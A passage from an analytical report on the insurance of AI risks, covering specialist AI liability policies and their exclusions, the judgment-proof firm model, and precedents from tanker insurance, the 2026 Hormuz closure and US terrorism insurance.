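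| AIUC AI liability | An agent gives false output, infringes copyright or leaks data | Businesses with AI agents that have passed an AIUC audit |
| Testudo AI liability | Someone brings a claim over generative AI output | Businesses that use another company's AI |
| Coalition deepfake endorsement | Somebody impersonates the business with fake audio or video | Businesses with Coalition cyber cover |

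Munich Re's product, on sale since 2018, is the oldest and works least like ordinary liability insurance. The booking company might guarantee to its hospitals that the tool will double-book no more than 1% of appointments. If the rate rises to 3%, the company compensates the hospitals and Munich Re covers the cost. Nobody has to prove negligence, and Munich Re can cap what it pays on each guarantee.

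Testudo's policy is closer to standard insurance. It covers injuries, property damage, defamation, copyright claims and data leaks caused by AI output, so it restores much of what CG 40 47 excludes. Testudo has promised customers it won't require long audits. AIUC instead ties its cover to an audit against its own safety standard, which gives it a better chance of finding careless customers.

Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. PYMNTS reports that limits across the specialist market range from $2 million to $50 million, and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Larger insurers also sell AI cover. HSB, part of Munich Re, launched a policy for small businesses in March 2026, and CFC, a London insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026.

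A $25 million policy would be generous for the booking company, which has $15 million in assets, but a bank that uses AI in millions of transactions might lose more than $25 million in a single afternoon.

### Which AI losses the market covers

Leung and colleagues made the most detailed map of this market in May 2026. They listed 55 ways in which AI can cause losses, mostly from catalogues that computer security experts use. They compared the list with 26 insurance items: 14 AI products, six older kinds of policy such as cyber and D&O, and six sets of exclusions.

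That gave 1,430 pairs of a threat and an insurance item. Three people independently sorted each pair into one of four categories, using AI models to help find documents, and settled disagreements by discussion. They counted a threat as covered if an insurer's public materials named it or used wording that plainly included it, silent if it was unclear whether the policy would pay, and excluded if a clause removed it from coverage. The fourth category was for pairs with no public position.

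Most pairs (969) fell into that last category. Of the 461 pairs where insurers had taken some visible position, 243 were covered, 127 were silent and 91 were excluded. Nine products covered copyright infringement, which was among the best-covered threats, and eight covered false statements by a model. No product covered "shadow AI", in which employees use AI tools without their employer's permission.

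The figure for covered threats, 53% of visible positions, is an upper bound. Leung and colleagues relied on insurers' marketing, and a product page that advertises cover for "hallucinations" may describe a contract with many conditions. They also coded only three exclusions for the ISO forms, compared with 39 for Berkley's clause, because they counted just the threats that the forms' public wording directly captures. Coding the ISO forms as broadly as Berkley's clause would add 36 exclusions and lower the covered share to about half.

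Another table, which CSIS reprints from the Geneva Association, shows much less coverage. It compares 14 AI risks with eight standard kinds of corporate insurance, and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, nine as limited and 13 as available. Most of the difference probably comes from what each table counts. The Geneva Association's table leaves out specialist AI products, which make up more than half of the items in the other study. It also has no category for policies that were never meant to cover a given loss, such as cyber insurance for employment discrimination, which a business's employment insurance may cover instead.

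The products also don't closely match what goes wrong in practice. A companion paper to the 55-threat study matched those threats with 3,054 public AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, which appeared in none of the recorded incidents. Three covered deepfake fraud, the most common type of recent incident. Drift may be common without making the news, so Munich Re may still be insuring a real problem. But the mismatch suggests that insurers have started with losses they can measure and contain.

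Only one of the 55 threats, the failure of a model that many businesses share, involves losses that spread across the whole economy. No product explicitly covered it. AIUC's policy, Apollo's policy for autonomous systems and standard cyber insurance did not explicitly exclude it either, so an individual business hit by such a failure might still be able to claim.

### Older exclusions and the largest losses

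Insurers excluded many of the worst outcomes long before their policies mentioned AI. Standard liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, which are insured separately. They also exclude war, and PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reports that ISO updated its war exclusion in the same package of forms that introduced the AI clauses. Some recent war clauses also apply to cyberattacks. Cyber policies generally exclude the failure of power grids and other critical infrastructure, and insurers have begun adding cyber exclusions to other kinds of policies.

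Suppose an AI agent shuts down a regional power grid for two weeks and a food factory loses all its stock. The factory's cyber insurer may refuse to pay because the loss came from an infrastructure failure. Its property insurer may refuse because the cause was a cyberattack. If a foreign government ordered the attack, both may also cite their war exclusions. The factory could sue the company that built the agent, but that company's liability insurer may have excluded AI, infrastructure failure or both.

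In this case, removing the AI exclusion might not change who pays. The same is true of a nuclear accident or a war in which AI played some part. AI exclusions therefore matter most for losses that no older clause applies to, such as those caused when a medical model gives thousands of patients the wrong dose.

They also matter for the earlier example of 10,000 businesses that each lose $5 million through a fault in the same model. War and nuclear clauses would not apply, and an infrastructure clause might not either, if its definition leaves out AI providers. Each business would claim on its own policy, and private insurers could end up owing much of the $50 billion, a catastrophe that none of them would knowingly have agreed to cover. Silent cover is therefore the main way a catastrophic AI loss might still reach private insurers.

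### The comparison with cyber insurance

Many people in the industry expect AI to repeat the history of cyber insurance, in which insurers removed hacking from ordinary policies and then sold cover for it separately. Lyons thinks this is happening again, but faster. If so, the current exclusions are a step toward a separate market for AI cover, and it is too early to call AI uninsurable.

According to CSIS, the first cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s, with narrow cover and very low limits. ISO introduced its cyber exclusions over the 2000s and 2010s, while this separate market was growing. Large breaches between 2013 and 2017, at companies such as Target and Equifax, gave insurers the loss data they needed, and American customers came to spend several billion dollars a year on cyber policies. So when a business lost cyber cover from its general policy, it could usually buy some elsewhere.

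Among AI customers, a large company can buy cover from Armilla or AIUC today, but Trades Coverage found that building contractors had no separate AI product available from a state-licensed insurer to replace the excluded cover. Insuraviews expects insurers to make some exclusions absolute and to write others that restore cover for customers who disclose their AI use and let someone audit it. That seems likely for ordinary losses, since more than two-thirds of the business insurance buyers the Geneva Association surveyed said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit generative AI cover.

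CSIS doubts that the comparison extends to correlated losses, because a cyber breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software, whereas a fault in a shared model could. That argument understates how correlated cyber losses can be. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers at businesses around the world, an outage CSIS cites elsewhere in the same paper.

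Cyber insurers built a profitable business covering data breaches and ransom demands without solving the problem of correlated losses, and they still exclude war and infrastructure failure. If AI insurance follows the same course, insurers will eventually sell good cover for ordinary AI losses, such as those from a hospital chatbot's mistakes, but will still exclude catastrophic ones, such as those from an attack on the national grid.

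Cyber insurance is also a poor precedent for expecting insurers to improve safety, because an insurance market can mature commercially without making its customers much more careful. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study CSIS summarises, conclude that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently.

### What a frontier developer can buy

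The specialist products are mostly closed to frontier developers. Testudo said before its launch that it would not yet insure companies that develop generative AI, or vendors that customise foundation models, because E&O policies already cover them. Mosaic, a specialist insurer that covers some AI-enhanced software, declined to insure risks from large language models such as ChatGPT and called their outputs "a black box", according to Tom's Hardware. AXA XL offers an addition to its cyber policy for companies that develop their own generative models, but it covers poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act, which are all far less severe than a mass-casualty event.

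Testudo's reason for turning developers away is only partly reassuring. E&O insurance is designed for technology companies, but it usually covers customers' financial losses, not deaths and injuries. Those normally fall under general liability insurance, where CG 40 47 may apply.

Insurers will still sell developers some cover case by case. The largest reported cover for AI risks is OpenAI's, at up to $300 million. Kalinich of Aon, which arranged it, says the insurance industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for frontier developers. Specialist AI policies for deployers only go up to about $50 million, but deployers' older policies may also cover AI losses without mentioning AI.

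In practice, then, developers can buy at most a few hundred million dollars of cover, and they may be unable to buy any for the kinds of disaster that older clauses exclude. Private insurers could in principle carry far more. Even a $1 billion accident would cost more than three times the largest AI cover that any developer has reportedly bought.

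## How losing cover can change what a firm does

A developer that loses a $300 million liability policy has more of its own money at stake in an accident it can survive. In a disaster large enough to bankrupt it, its owners lose their whole investment with or without the policy. Whether losing cover gives a firm a financial reason to be more careful therefore depends on how the possible harm compares with what the firm owns.

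### The judgment-proof model

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) set out the standard economic model of a judgment-proof firm. The firm chooses how much to spend on care. More care makes an accident less likely, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The firm is legally liable for all the harm it causes, but it can't pay more than it owns.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, wrote the firm's side of this as a short formula. For a firm with assets A, facing an accident that has probability p and would cause harm D:

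Firm's expected cost = p × min(A, D)

The term min(A, D) is the smaller of A and D. The expected cost to society is p × D, so the firm's expected cost is lower than society's whenever the harm exceeds the firm's assets.

Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the developer's is only $100 million because it can't lose more than its assets. A precaution that halves the probability is worth $500 million a year to society and $50 million to the developer. If the precaution costs $60 million a year, a developer that considers only its own money won't take it.

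If this developer has a $300 million liability policy when the disaster happens, the insurer pays the victims $300 million, the developer loses its entire $100 billion, and almost $900 billion of harm goes uncompensated. If the insurer cancels the policy beforehand, the developer still loses $100 billion. The precaution is worth $50 million to the developer either way, so losing the policy gives it no new reason to take care.

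If a disaster costs D and the policy limit is L, the firm's own loss is min(A, D − L). The policy reduces the firm's loss only if D is less than A + L, which here is $100.3 billion.

The same developer might also have a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident, which it could easily afford. Without insurance, halving that chance is worth $5 million a year to the developer. Suppose instead that it has $300 million of cover, at a premium that stays the same however careful it is. It would then pay only $700 million of the harm itself, so halving the chance would be worth $3.5 million a year. A precaution that does this for $4 million a year makes sense for the developer only if it has no insurance, so in this case an insurer's refusal would make the developer safer.

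However, refusal has no such effect if the insurer had been basing the premium on risk. Halving the chance of the accident cuts the insurer's expected claims from $3 million a year to $1.5 million. If the premium falls by the same amount, the precaution is worth $5 million to the developer, the same as without insurance.

Refusal can even make a small firm less careful. Suppose a company with $200 million in assets faces the same $1 billion accident, and its customers insist that it carry $800 million of cover. If its insurer bases the premium on risk, halving the chance of an accident is worth $5 million a year to the company, of which $4 million comes from the lower premium. If the insurer stops offering cover and the customers drop their demand, halving the chance is worth only $1 million a year.

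The table gives the yearly value of halving the chance of an accident in each example, leaving out the insurer's expenses and its cost of capital.

| Firm, harm and cover | Value to society | Value to the firm, uninsured | Value to the firm, flat-priced cover | Value to the firm, risk-priced cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion firm, $1 trillion harm, $300 million cover | $500 million | $50 million | $50 million | $50.15 million |
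| $100 billion firm, $1 billion harm, $300 million cover | $5 million | $5 million | $3.5 million | $5 million |
| $200 million firm, $1 billion harm, $800 million cover | $5 million | $1 million | $1 million | $5 million |

All these figures are based on strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless, and Shavell found that this gives a judgment-proof firm a stronger reason to take care. Suppose the courts would call the trillion-dollar developer careless unless it took the $60 million precaution. Its expected liability is $100 million a year if it skips the precaution and nothing if it takes it, even if the disaster happens. The developer therefore saves money by taking a precaution it would reject under strict liability. But this works only if judges can tell which precautions a reasonable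 developer would take, which is hard when developers themselves disagree.

The formula can also give the wrong figure for how much a firm has at stake. A bankrupt company's owners lose its future profits as well as its present assets, so A may be larger than the assets on its balance sheet. But victims don't always win in court. If a developer expects to escape liability in four disasters out of five, perhaps because a criminal misused its model, each precaution is worth 80% less to it.

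A firm that might go bankrupt also gets a slight discount on safety, because money it spends on safety is money that victims can't collect later. In theory, such a firm could take too much care. Trout notes that the effect matters little when accidents are rare. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000, the discount is about a tenth of a percent.

### Evidence from firms that could not pay

Evidence from another hazardous industry supports the model. Trout cites the economist Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas producers in Texas, where a new insurance requirement made it harder for small producers to escape cleanup costs through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially and they produced less. Most of the lost output moved to larger firms with better records. Texas was adding insurance rather than removing it, but the result suggests that small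 producers had been careless partly because bankruptcy limited how much they could lose.

Firms can also make themselves judgment-proof on purpose. In a 1990 study that Trout cites, Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that attempts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had raised the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A large developer might similarly move its most dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets. Courts can make the parent company pay in such cases, but they rarely do.

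Loss of cover might also lead a firm to do less of a dangerous activity. If every insurer refuses, the effect on firms is the same as a legal ban on buying insurance, which Shavell included in the 1986 model. (The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for fear that it would weaken deterrence.) In the model, a ban can make firms leave an activity but can't make them start one, because it only removes an option.

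The firms that leave are those that dislike risk enough to have wanted insurance. Big companies are usually less averse to risk than individuals, since their shareholders can spread their money over many companies. A judgment-proof firm that cares only about its average outcome would not have chosen to buy cover. So the model gives little reason to expect that the largest developers would train fewer AI systems if insurers turned them away.

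### Whether insurers make firms safer

In Shavell's model, the effect of insurance on safety depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful its customers are. If it can, and charges accordingly, full insurance leads them to take the right amount of care. If it can't, fully insured customers take no care at all, because care costs money and doesn't reduce what they pay for insurance or accidents. The premium can make things slightly worse, since paying it leaves a firm with less to lose. Shavell therefore found that when insurers can't observe care, requiring firms to own a minimum amount of assets may be better than requiring them to insure.

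Legal scholars disagree about how well insurers regulate the firms they cover. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers often act as effective private regulators, because they study the causes of harm and lose money when they misjudge them. Insurers have written safety codes, audited customers, paid for research and lobbied for stricter laws. CSIS cites the National Fire Protection Association, which American fire insurers founded in 1896. It writes model fire codes that state and local governments almost always turn into law.

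Car insurers have paid for crash-test research since 1959. No driver would gain much by paying for it alone, and hundreds of millions of drivers couldn't easily agree to share the cost. Trout argues that a few large insurers could agree much more easily, and would all benefit from having fewer crashes to pay for.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz objected in 2022 that insurers often fail to offset the moral hazard they create. Sceptics point to insurers that charged too little to win customers, or could not agree on safety requirements. Some insurers encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability, which does nothing to prevent accidents.

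Both sides have examples, and Trout tries to work out when each is right. Insurers can improve safety only where something already makes firms careless, such as a lack of assets, a race for market share, overconfidence, or an expectation that the government will rescue them. Insurers have more carelessness to correct when the victims are strangers rather than customers. An airline with a poor safety record loses passengers, but a factory that poisons a river may not lose any buyers. Insurers also have more to correct when disasters are rare, because managers find rare disasters easy to ignore.

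Whether insurers correct the problem depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market. An insurer that pays for safety research also helps its competitors, so insurers in a crowded market may fund very little of it. For frontier AI, Trout favours a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual (one owned by its customers), covering a few large developers against catastrophes. Trout thinks such an insurer could do a lot to improve safety but doubts that one would form without government intervention.

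If Trout is right, developers have less to lose from refusal than the history of fire and car insurance might suggest, because the insurer that would discipline them doesn't exist yet. The small limits on offer are another reason to think so. In the trillion-dollar example, an insurer with a $300 million limit would save only $150,000 a year in expected claims by halving the risk, which would hardly pay for one experienced inspector. In the billion-dollar example, it would save $1.5 million, enough for a small team. Losing an insurer could therefore seriously weaken safeguards against billion-dollar accidents, but would probably do much less to weaken those against trillion-dollar ones. Some checks, such as testing how well a developer guards its models against theft, would help with both.

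### Iranian oil in 2012

The permission route can be much stronger than the price route, because a firm that can't show proof of insurance may lose its whole business. CSIS writes that for many businesses, "activities that cannot be insured are effectively prohibited". Its main example is oil shipping.

Shipowners insure themselves against oil spills, collisions and injuries through mutuals called protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. The clubs in the International Group insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage (Schuler, 2026, *Insurers Say War Cover Still Available for Gulf Voyages*). Nearly all major oil ports turn away tankers without this cover.

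In 2012 the European Union banned European companies from insuring ships that carried Iranian oil. Most of the insurance clubs and their reinsurers were based in Europe, so when the ban took full effect on July 1 it affected tankers from almost every country. CSIS reports that Iran's oil exports plummeted as a result. They fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.5 million in 2012, according to US government figures.

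But the trade never stopped completely, because governments that wanted the oil found other ways to insure it. In June 2012, Japan passed a law that had the state cover claims of up to about $7.6 billion for each tanker of Iranian crude, and Japanese buyers kept importing. South Korea suspended its purchases in July and resumed them that autumn, using Iranian tankers with Iranian insurance. China also took deliveries in Iranian ships.

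A club would normally cover an oil spill up to $1 billion. India let its state-owned insurers provide $50 million of liability cover per voyage, and Indian ports accepted it. Requiring proof of insurance stops a trade only if whoever requires it would rather lose the trade than accept weaker insurance.

Other sanctions explain much of the fall in exports. The EU, which had been buying roughly half a million barrels a day, stopped buying Iranian oil the day its insurance ban took full effect. The United States was threatening foreign banks that handled payments for Iranian oil, and it spared only countries that kept cutting their purchases. Iran's exports fell further in 2013, to about 1.1 million barrels a day, although its main Asian customers had found substitute insurance by then. Losing the clubs' cover probably disrupted shipments for a few weeks or months, while the bank sanctions and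 the European boycott caused the lasting fall in exports.

### Russian oil since 2022

Western governments tried a milder version on Russia in December 2022. Their companies could insure a cargo of Russian crude only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. The governments wanted to reduce Russia's income without cutting off the world's supply of its oil, so they left shipowners a way to keep their cover.

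Russia's crude exports by sea dipped for a few weeks and then recovered. Many cargoes moved to a "shadow fleet" of older tankers with obscure owners. Russian insurers, backed by a state-owned reinsurer, covered many of these ships, and India approved several of those insurers for ships entering its ports.

Russia had more ships and money than Iran, and the price cap was never meant to stop its trade. The quick recovery is therefore weak evidence about a complete loss of insurance, but better evidence about who takes over when the usual insurers leave. The tankers that replaced those the clubs had insured were generally older, and their insurers were less certain to pay for a large spill. In 2024 Norway's financial regulator found that Ro Marine had been selling liability insurance without a licence. Its customers included shadow-fleet tankers, which a port that checked only for a certificate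 might have let in.

The clearest interruption came in December 2022, when Turkey began demanding a letter from each tanker's insurer confirming that the ship's cover would hold throughout its passage of the Turkish straits. The clubs refused to promise payment for a ship that might turn out to be breaking sanctions. More than 20 tankers waited, many for over a week, until the two sides agreed on the wording. Most were carrying oil from Kazakhstan, which the sanctions on Russian oil did not cover.

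Restrictions on insurance can also spread through reinsurance. *War cover available for Hormuz trades but transit challenges remain* (Lin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the EU, Britain and Canada had lowered their caps to $44.10 a barrel, while the US cap was still $60. The American Club, a P&I club in the International Group, follows the stricter European and British rules because its reinsurance comes from those markets.

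### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

American and Israeli forces went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. The Strait of Hormuz, through which about 20 million barrels of oil normally pass each day, was soon almost empty of ships. CSIS argues that this was partly because insurers removed P&I war cover on March 5, which made the passage too great a financial risk for shipowners.

The timing suggests that the loss of cover did not cause most of the fall in shipping traffic. On March 1 several clubs gave 72 hours' notice that they were cancelling certain war policies, because their own reinsurers had withdrawn. Schuler reports that the notices took effect on March 5, and that ships had made at least 40 transits since March 1. That is about ten a day, compared with an average of 135 in February according to Lin, so traffic had already fallen by around 90% while the old policies were still in force.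 Some owners may have stayed away because they expected their cover to lapse during the voyage, but missiles and drones were also hitting merchant ships.

Cancelling a war policy also doesn't have to leave a ship uninsured. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026), which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, explained that the right to cancel lets insurers charge almost nothing in peacetime and set a new price when danger rises. Bloomberg's *Insurance Clubs to Halt Ship War-Risk Cover in Persian Gulf* (2026) noted on March 2 that other insurers were still offering cover. In the association's survey that week, 88% of the marine war insurers that replied were still willing to insure ships with international links, and over 90% were willing to insure cargo.

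The association had an obvious interest in denying that its members had closed the strait, and their willingness to quote doesn't show that they sold policies. Still, it argued that captains and owners thought the passage too dangerous for their crews, and at least 11 people had died by March 23. An underwriting director at the American P&I Club gave the same explanation in *Washington's $40 billion Hormuz insurance fix* (Sellers).

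Cover was expensive. Sellers reports a price of around $3 million to insure a $100 million tanker for one transit, and quotes of $10 million to $14 million for the largest tankers with American links. Tankers of that size carry about 2 million barrels, so even the highest quote comes to $7 a barrel. That is a substantial extra cost, but buyers desperate for oil could probably have paid it.

Most of the ships that entered the Gulf in the first three weeks were under sanctions or in the shadow fleet, according to the Lloyd's Market Association. It also believed that over 60% of all traffic either had links to Iran or had negotiated Iran's consent. Iran was presumably less likely to attack these ships, which would explain why ships with some of the weakest insurance were crossing while well-insured ones stayed at anchor.

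The US government treated the closure as an insurance problem anyway. On March 6 it announced a plan to reinsure up to $20 billion of losses, as Bloomberg's *US Launches $20 Billion Reinsurance Plan to Ease Gulf Oil Trade* (2026) reported. In April the insurer Chubb and six other American companies doubled the total to $40 billion, according to Marine Link's *DFC, Chubb Announce Additional Partners and Maritime Reinsurance Coverage* (2026).

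Two months after its launch, the scheme had covered no ships. But only ships under US naval escort qualified, and the navy had guided just two through the strait by early May, so nobody found out whether cheap government cover alone would have persuaded owners to sail.

Normal traffic through the Strait of Hormuz stopped for more than 100 days, according to Arab News' *Strait of Hormuz reopens* (2026). It began to return when Iran and the United States signed an interim peace deal in mid-June. Ships made 25 crossings on June 18, over five times the daily average earlier that month, according to Marine Link's *Oil Shipments Through Hormuz Pick Up on Back End of Ceasefire* (2026). The next day, Chubb and several Lloyd's insurers launched a joint scheme offering up to $200 million of cover for a ship and its liabilities and another $200 million for cargo. Private insurers had mostly replaced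 the policies they had cancelled, at a higher price.

*Hormuz Ship Insurance Demand Drops as Owners Get Nervous* (Longley and Kehnscherper, 2026) reports that brokers and underwriters received fewer requests for quotes after the truce nearly collapsed in July. Owners who wanted to sail but couldn't find cover would have kept asking, so the drop suggests that fewer owners wanted to sail. Insurers also became more reluctant. The price of war cover rose from 0.25% of a ship's value before the war to between 7.5% and 10% by July 22, according to S&P Global's *Middle East shipping insurance costs rise on Hormuz risks* (2026).

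Oil nevertheless began flowing again without a lasting peace. By October, American banks estimated that Middle Eastern crude exports were returning toward their pre-war level (Longley 2026, *No Lights, No Radio*). US forces helped ships choose routes and avoid mines, and tankers often crossed at night with their lights off. The passage was still dangerous, and another ship became a total loss in mid-October.

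Military protection therefore seems to have mattered more than the price of insurance, although high profits also attracted shipowners. The war is a poor test of what happens when insurers refuse, because most kept offering cover. If cover had disappeared altogether, that alone might have closed the strait, since contracts or the law often bar ships without war cover from entering dangerous waters.

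### American oil ports in 1994

The closest parallel to a law making AI developers buy insurance comes from American oil ports in 1994, where insurers refused to provide a guarantee required by the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Congress passed the act after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. It made shipowners liable for spills, generally up to a limit that rose with the size of the ship. For a large tanker, the limit was $1,200 per gross ton, or $120 million for a ship of 100,000 tons. The owner had to prove to the Coast Guard that it could pay that amount, usually by naming a guarantor whom victims could sue directly.

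The P&I clubs were willing to insure spills but refused to be guarantors. They normally reimbursed owners who had already paid a claim, and they could refuse to reimburse an owner who had broken the club's rules. As guarantors, they would have lost many of those defences. Shipowners warned that tankers would stop serving the United States, which imported about half its oil.

Tankers kept coming after the Coast Guard's deadline of December 28, 1994, took effect, because new companies, such as Shoreline Mutual in Bermuda, had formed to sell the guarantees. The clubs still insured the same ships against spills, so the new guarantors mainly took on the risk that a club would not pay. The clubs' refusal cost shipowners an extra fee but didn't interrupt the trade.

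The insurers' threat turned out to be empty, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to make AI developers insure. But a large tanker's owner had to guarantee only $120 million, a small fraction of the billions of dollars that the Exxon Valdez spill cost Exxon. The clubs also still carried most of the underlying risk. A law that demanded $100 billion of cover from an AI developer could not rely on insurers already carrying most of the risk.

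The new liabilities did drive at least one rich company away from most American ports. In 1990 Royal Dutch/Shell said it would stop sending its own tankers there, because state laws could make it pay without limit for a spill. Other owners' ships could still deliver the oil, and many of those owners had far less to lose than Shell. The judgment-proof model predicts that the price route will work this way, and it may have left some of the trade to less careful owners.

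Tanker spills in American waters fell sharply after the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But the act also phased in double hulls and raised the cost of a spill for every owner, so it's hard to know how much of the drop came from its insurance requirement.

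## Terrorism and aviation cover after September 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering most terrorism in the United States. No private company replaced them on a similar scale, unlike in 1994, when the shipping clubs refused to guarantee payment for American oil spills and new private companies sold the guarantees instead. Many businesses went without terrorism cover for about a year, until the federal government agreed to share the losses. Airlines also lost much of their liability cover in September 2001, but governments replaced it within days.

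### How terrorism cover disappeared

Before the attacks, American business policies normally covered terrorism damage without a separate charge. GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2001), testimony from the agency that audits federal programmes for Congress, describes such cover as an ordinary part of an insurance contract.

In early 2002 the estimated insured loss was about $40 billion, the largest in history, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Lack Of Terrorism Cover Lamented* (2002). The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) puts it at $59 billion in 2024 prices, or roughly $33 billion at the time. Reinsurers paid about two-thirds of it. Share prices also fell after the attacks, so insurers' investments lost value as the claims arrived.

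Insurers paid claims from the September 2001 attacks, but they didn't want to cover future attacks on the same terms. They believed nobody could estimate how often attacks would happen or how much they would cost, according to GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2002).

Reinsurers were the first to stop covering terrorism. Most reinsurance contracts came up for renewal on January 1, 2002, and reinsurers didn't need state approval to change their wording. An insurer could lose its terrorism reinsurance that day and still owe terrorism cover on every policy it had sold in the previous year. If it had sold a one-year policy in November, it would bear the whole terrorism risk on that policy for more than ten months.

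Insurers needed regulators' permission to exclude terrorism from their policies and leave customers with the risk. By late February 2002, 45 states had approved standard terrorism exclusions written by ISO, which later wrote the generative AI exclusions. California and New York were among the states that had not. The property exclusion generally applied only if an attack caused more than $25 million of insured damage across the whole industry, so insurers still covered damage from a small bomb but not from attacks that could produce many large claims at once.

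State law did not let insurers exclude terrorism from workers' compensation, which pays employees who are hurt at work. An insurer that covered thousands of people in one tower could reduce its terrorism risk only by turning employers away.

### How the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act works

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. It gave insurers federal support in return for offering the cover again. By U.S. Treasury's account, the scheme now works as follows:

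1. Insurers must offer terrorism cover with most kinds of commercial property and liability policy, on much the same terms as the rest of the policy. The Act doesn't set the price, and customers can decline.
2. After an attack, the Treasury secretary decides whether to certify it as terrorism. The attacker must have meant to coerce the public or influence the government, and insured losses must reach at least $5 million. An accident at an AI company would not qualify.
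3. The government pays nothing unless certified attacks cause more than $200 million of insured losses across the industry in a year.
4. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums from the previous year in the covered kinds of insurance.
5. Above the deductible, the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20%.
6. Once total insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, the government pays nothing more, and neither does any insurer that has met its deductible. The policyholders bear the rest.
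7. The government then recovers some or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial policies, including those of customers who declined terrorism cover.

The surcharge depends on how much insurers have paid out of their own funds. If that total is below a threshold, set at $58.7 billion for 2026, the Treasury must recover its spending up to the shortfall, and it must collect 140% of that amount. It may also recover spending beyond the shortfall.

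Suppose an attack causes $30 billion of insured losses, shared equally by ten insurers that each collected $5 billion in premiums the year before. Each insurer loses $3 billion and pays the first $1 billion as its deductible. The government pays $1.6 billion of the remaining $2 billion, and the insurer pays $400 million. In total, the insurers pay $14 billion and the government pays $16 billion. The government then has to collect $22.4 billion in surcharges, about 7% of a year's premiums in the covered lines.

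The split changes if more insurers share the loss or the attack is larger. The figures in the table are still based on each insurer having collected $5 billion in premiums.

| | $30 billion loss, 10 insurers | $30 billion loss, 30 insurers | $100 billion loss, 10 insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers' deductibles | $10 billion | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Insurers' 20% share above the deductible | $4 billion | $0 | $18 billion |
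| Federal payment | $16 billion | $0 | $72 billion |
| Required surcharges on policyholders | $22.4 billion | $0 | $43 billion |
| Final result for taxpayers | $6.4 billion gain | No cost | $29 billion cost |

For a loss of $30 billion, the Act works like an expensive emergency loan that commercial policyholders repay. Taxpayers have to bear part of the cost only when losses are much larger. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* explains that the government doesn't have to recover any of its payments for the very largest losses.

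Firms that insure themselves through a captive can gain a lot from the Act. A captive may cover an expensive building for a modest premium, so its deductible is also small. Each year Treasury asks insurers to calculate how a hypothetical attack would affect them. In the 2025 scenario, an attack in Newark caused about $1.5 billion of insured losses. The government would have paid $281 million, 98% of it to captives.

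The 2026 scenario was a physical and cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. Cyber claims made up almost 90% of the $14.6 billion loss. Captives would have received nearly half of the $4.8 billion federal payment. In both scenarios, surcharges on all commercial policyholders would repay the government, so a captive's owner could pass part of its loss to businesses unconnected to the attack.

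The Act also lets insurers exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks where state law allows. If terrorists used an AI system to design a disease, many property policies would pay nothing even after the Treasury certified the attack. Workers' compensation would still have to cover employees who fell ill because of their work.

Insurers pay nothing in advance for the government's promise to share terrorism losses. They earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, and captive insurers earned another $13 billion. The Treasury has not certified any attack as an act of terrorism in that time, not even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013.

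### A temporary law, four times renewed

Congress meant the Act to last three years, while insurers worked out how to provide terrorism cover without federal help, according to GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2004). Congress has renewed the Act four times, and the current version expires at the end of 2027.

In December 2026 Congress was close to renewing the programme again. The House had voted 373 to 15 in June for a seven-year extension that would also raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million (IA Magazine, *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization*). The Senate passed a different bill on September 28 (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). It would also extend the programme until 2034. The House scheduled a vote on the Senate bill for December 8 (Newsroom America, *House Returns Tuesday to Vote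 on Postal Facility Namings*, 2026).

Successive renewals of the Act have moved more of the risk to private insurers. In 2003 the deductible was 7% of premiums and the government paid 90% of losses above it. Insurers have stayed in the market while taking on a larger share, so some of the risk they refused in 2002 was insurable once the government covered the worst losses. But several insurance groups told Treasury that private companies would not provide enough cover without the Act. These groups benefit from free federal support, although state regulators said much the same.

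The Act lapsed for 12 days at the start of 2015. Insurers had filed exclusions in advance, and these took effect automatically when the Act lapsed, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office. The office, which was promoting the 2026 renewal, says this left terrorism cover effectively unavailable nationwide. The lapse is a poor guide to how businesses would behave without the Act, because almost everyone expected Congress to restore it.

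### Britain's Pool Re

Britain had faced the same problem a decade earlier. In April 1992 an Irish Republican Army bomb badly damaged the Baltic Exchange in London's financial district. Reinsurers responded by withdrawing terrorism cover for British commercial property, and insurers prepared to do the same. In 1993 the government and the industry set up Pool Re, a reinsurer owned by its member insurers.

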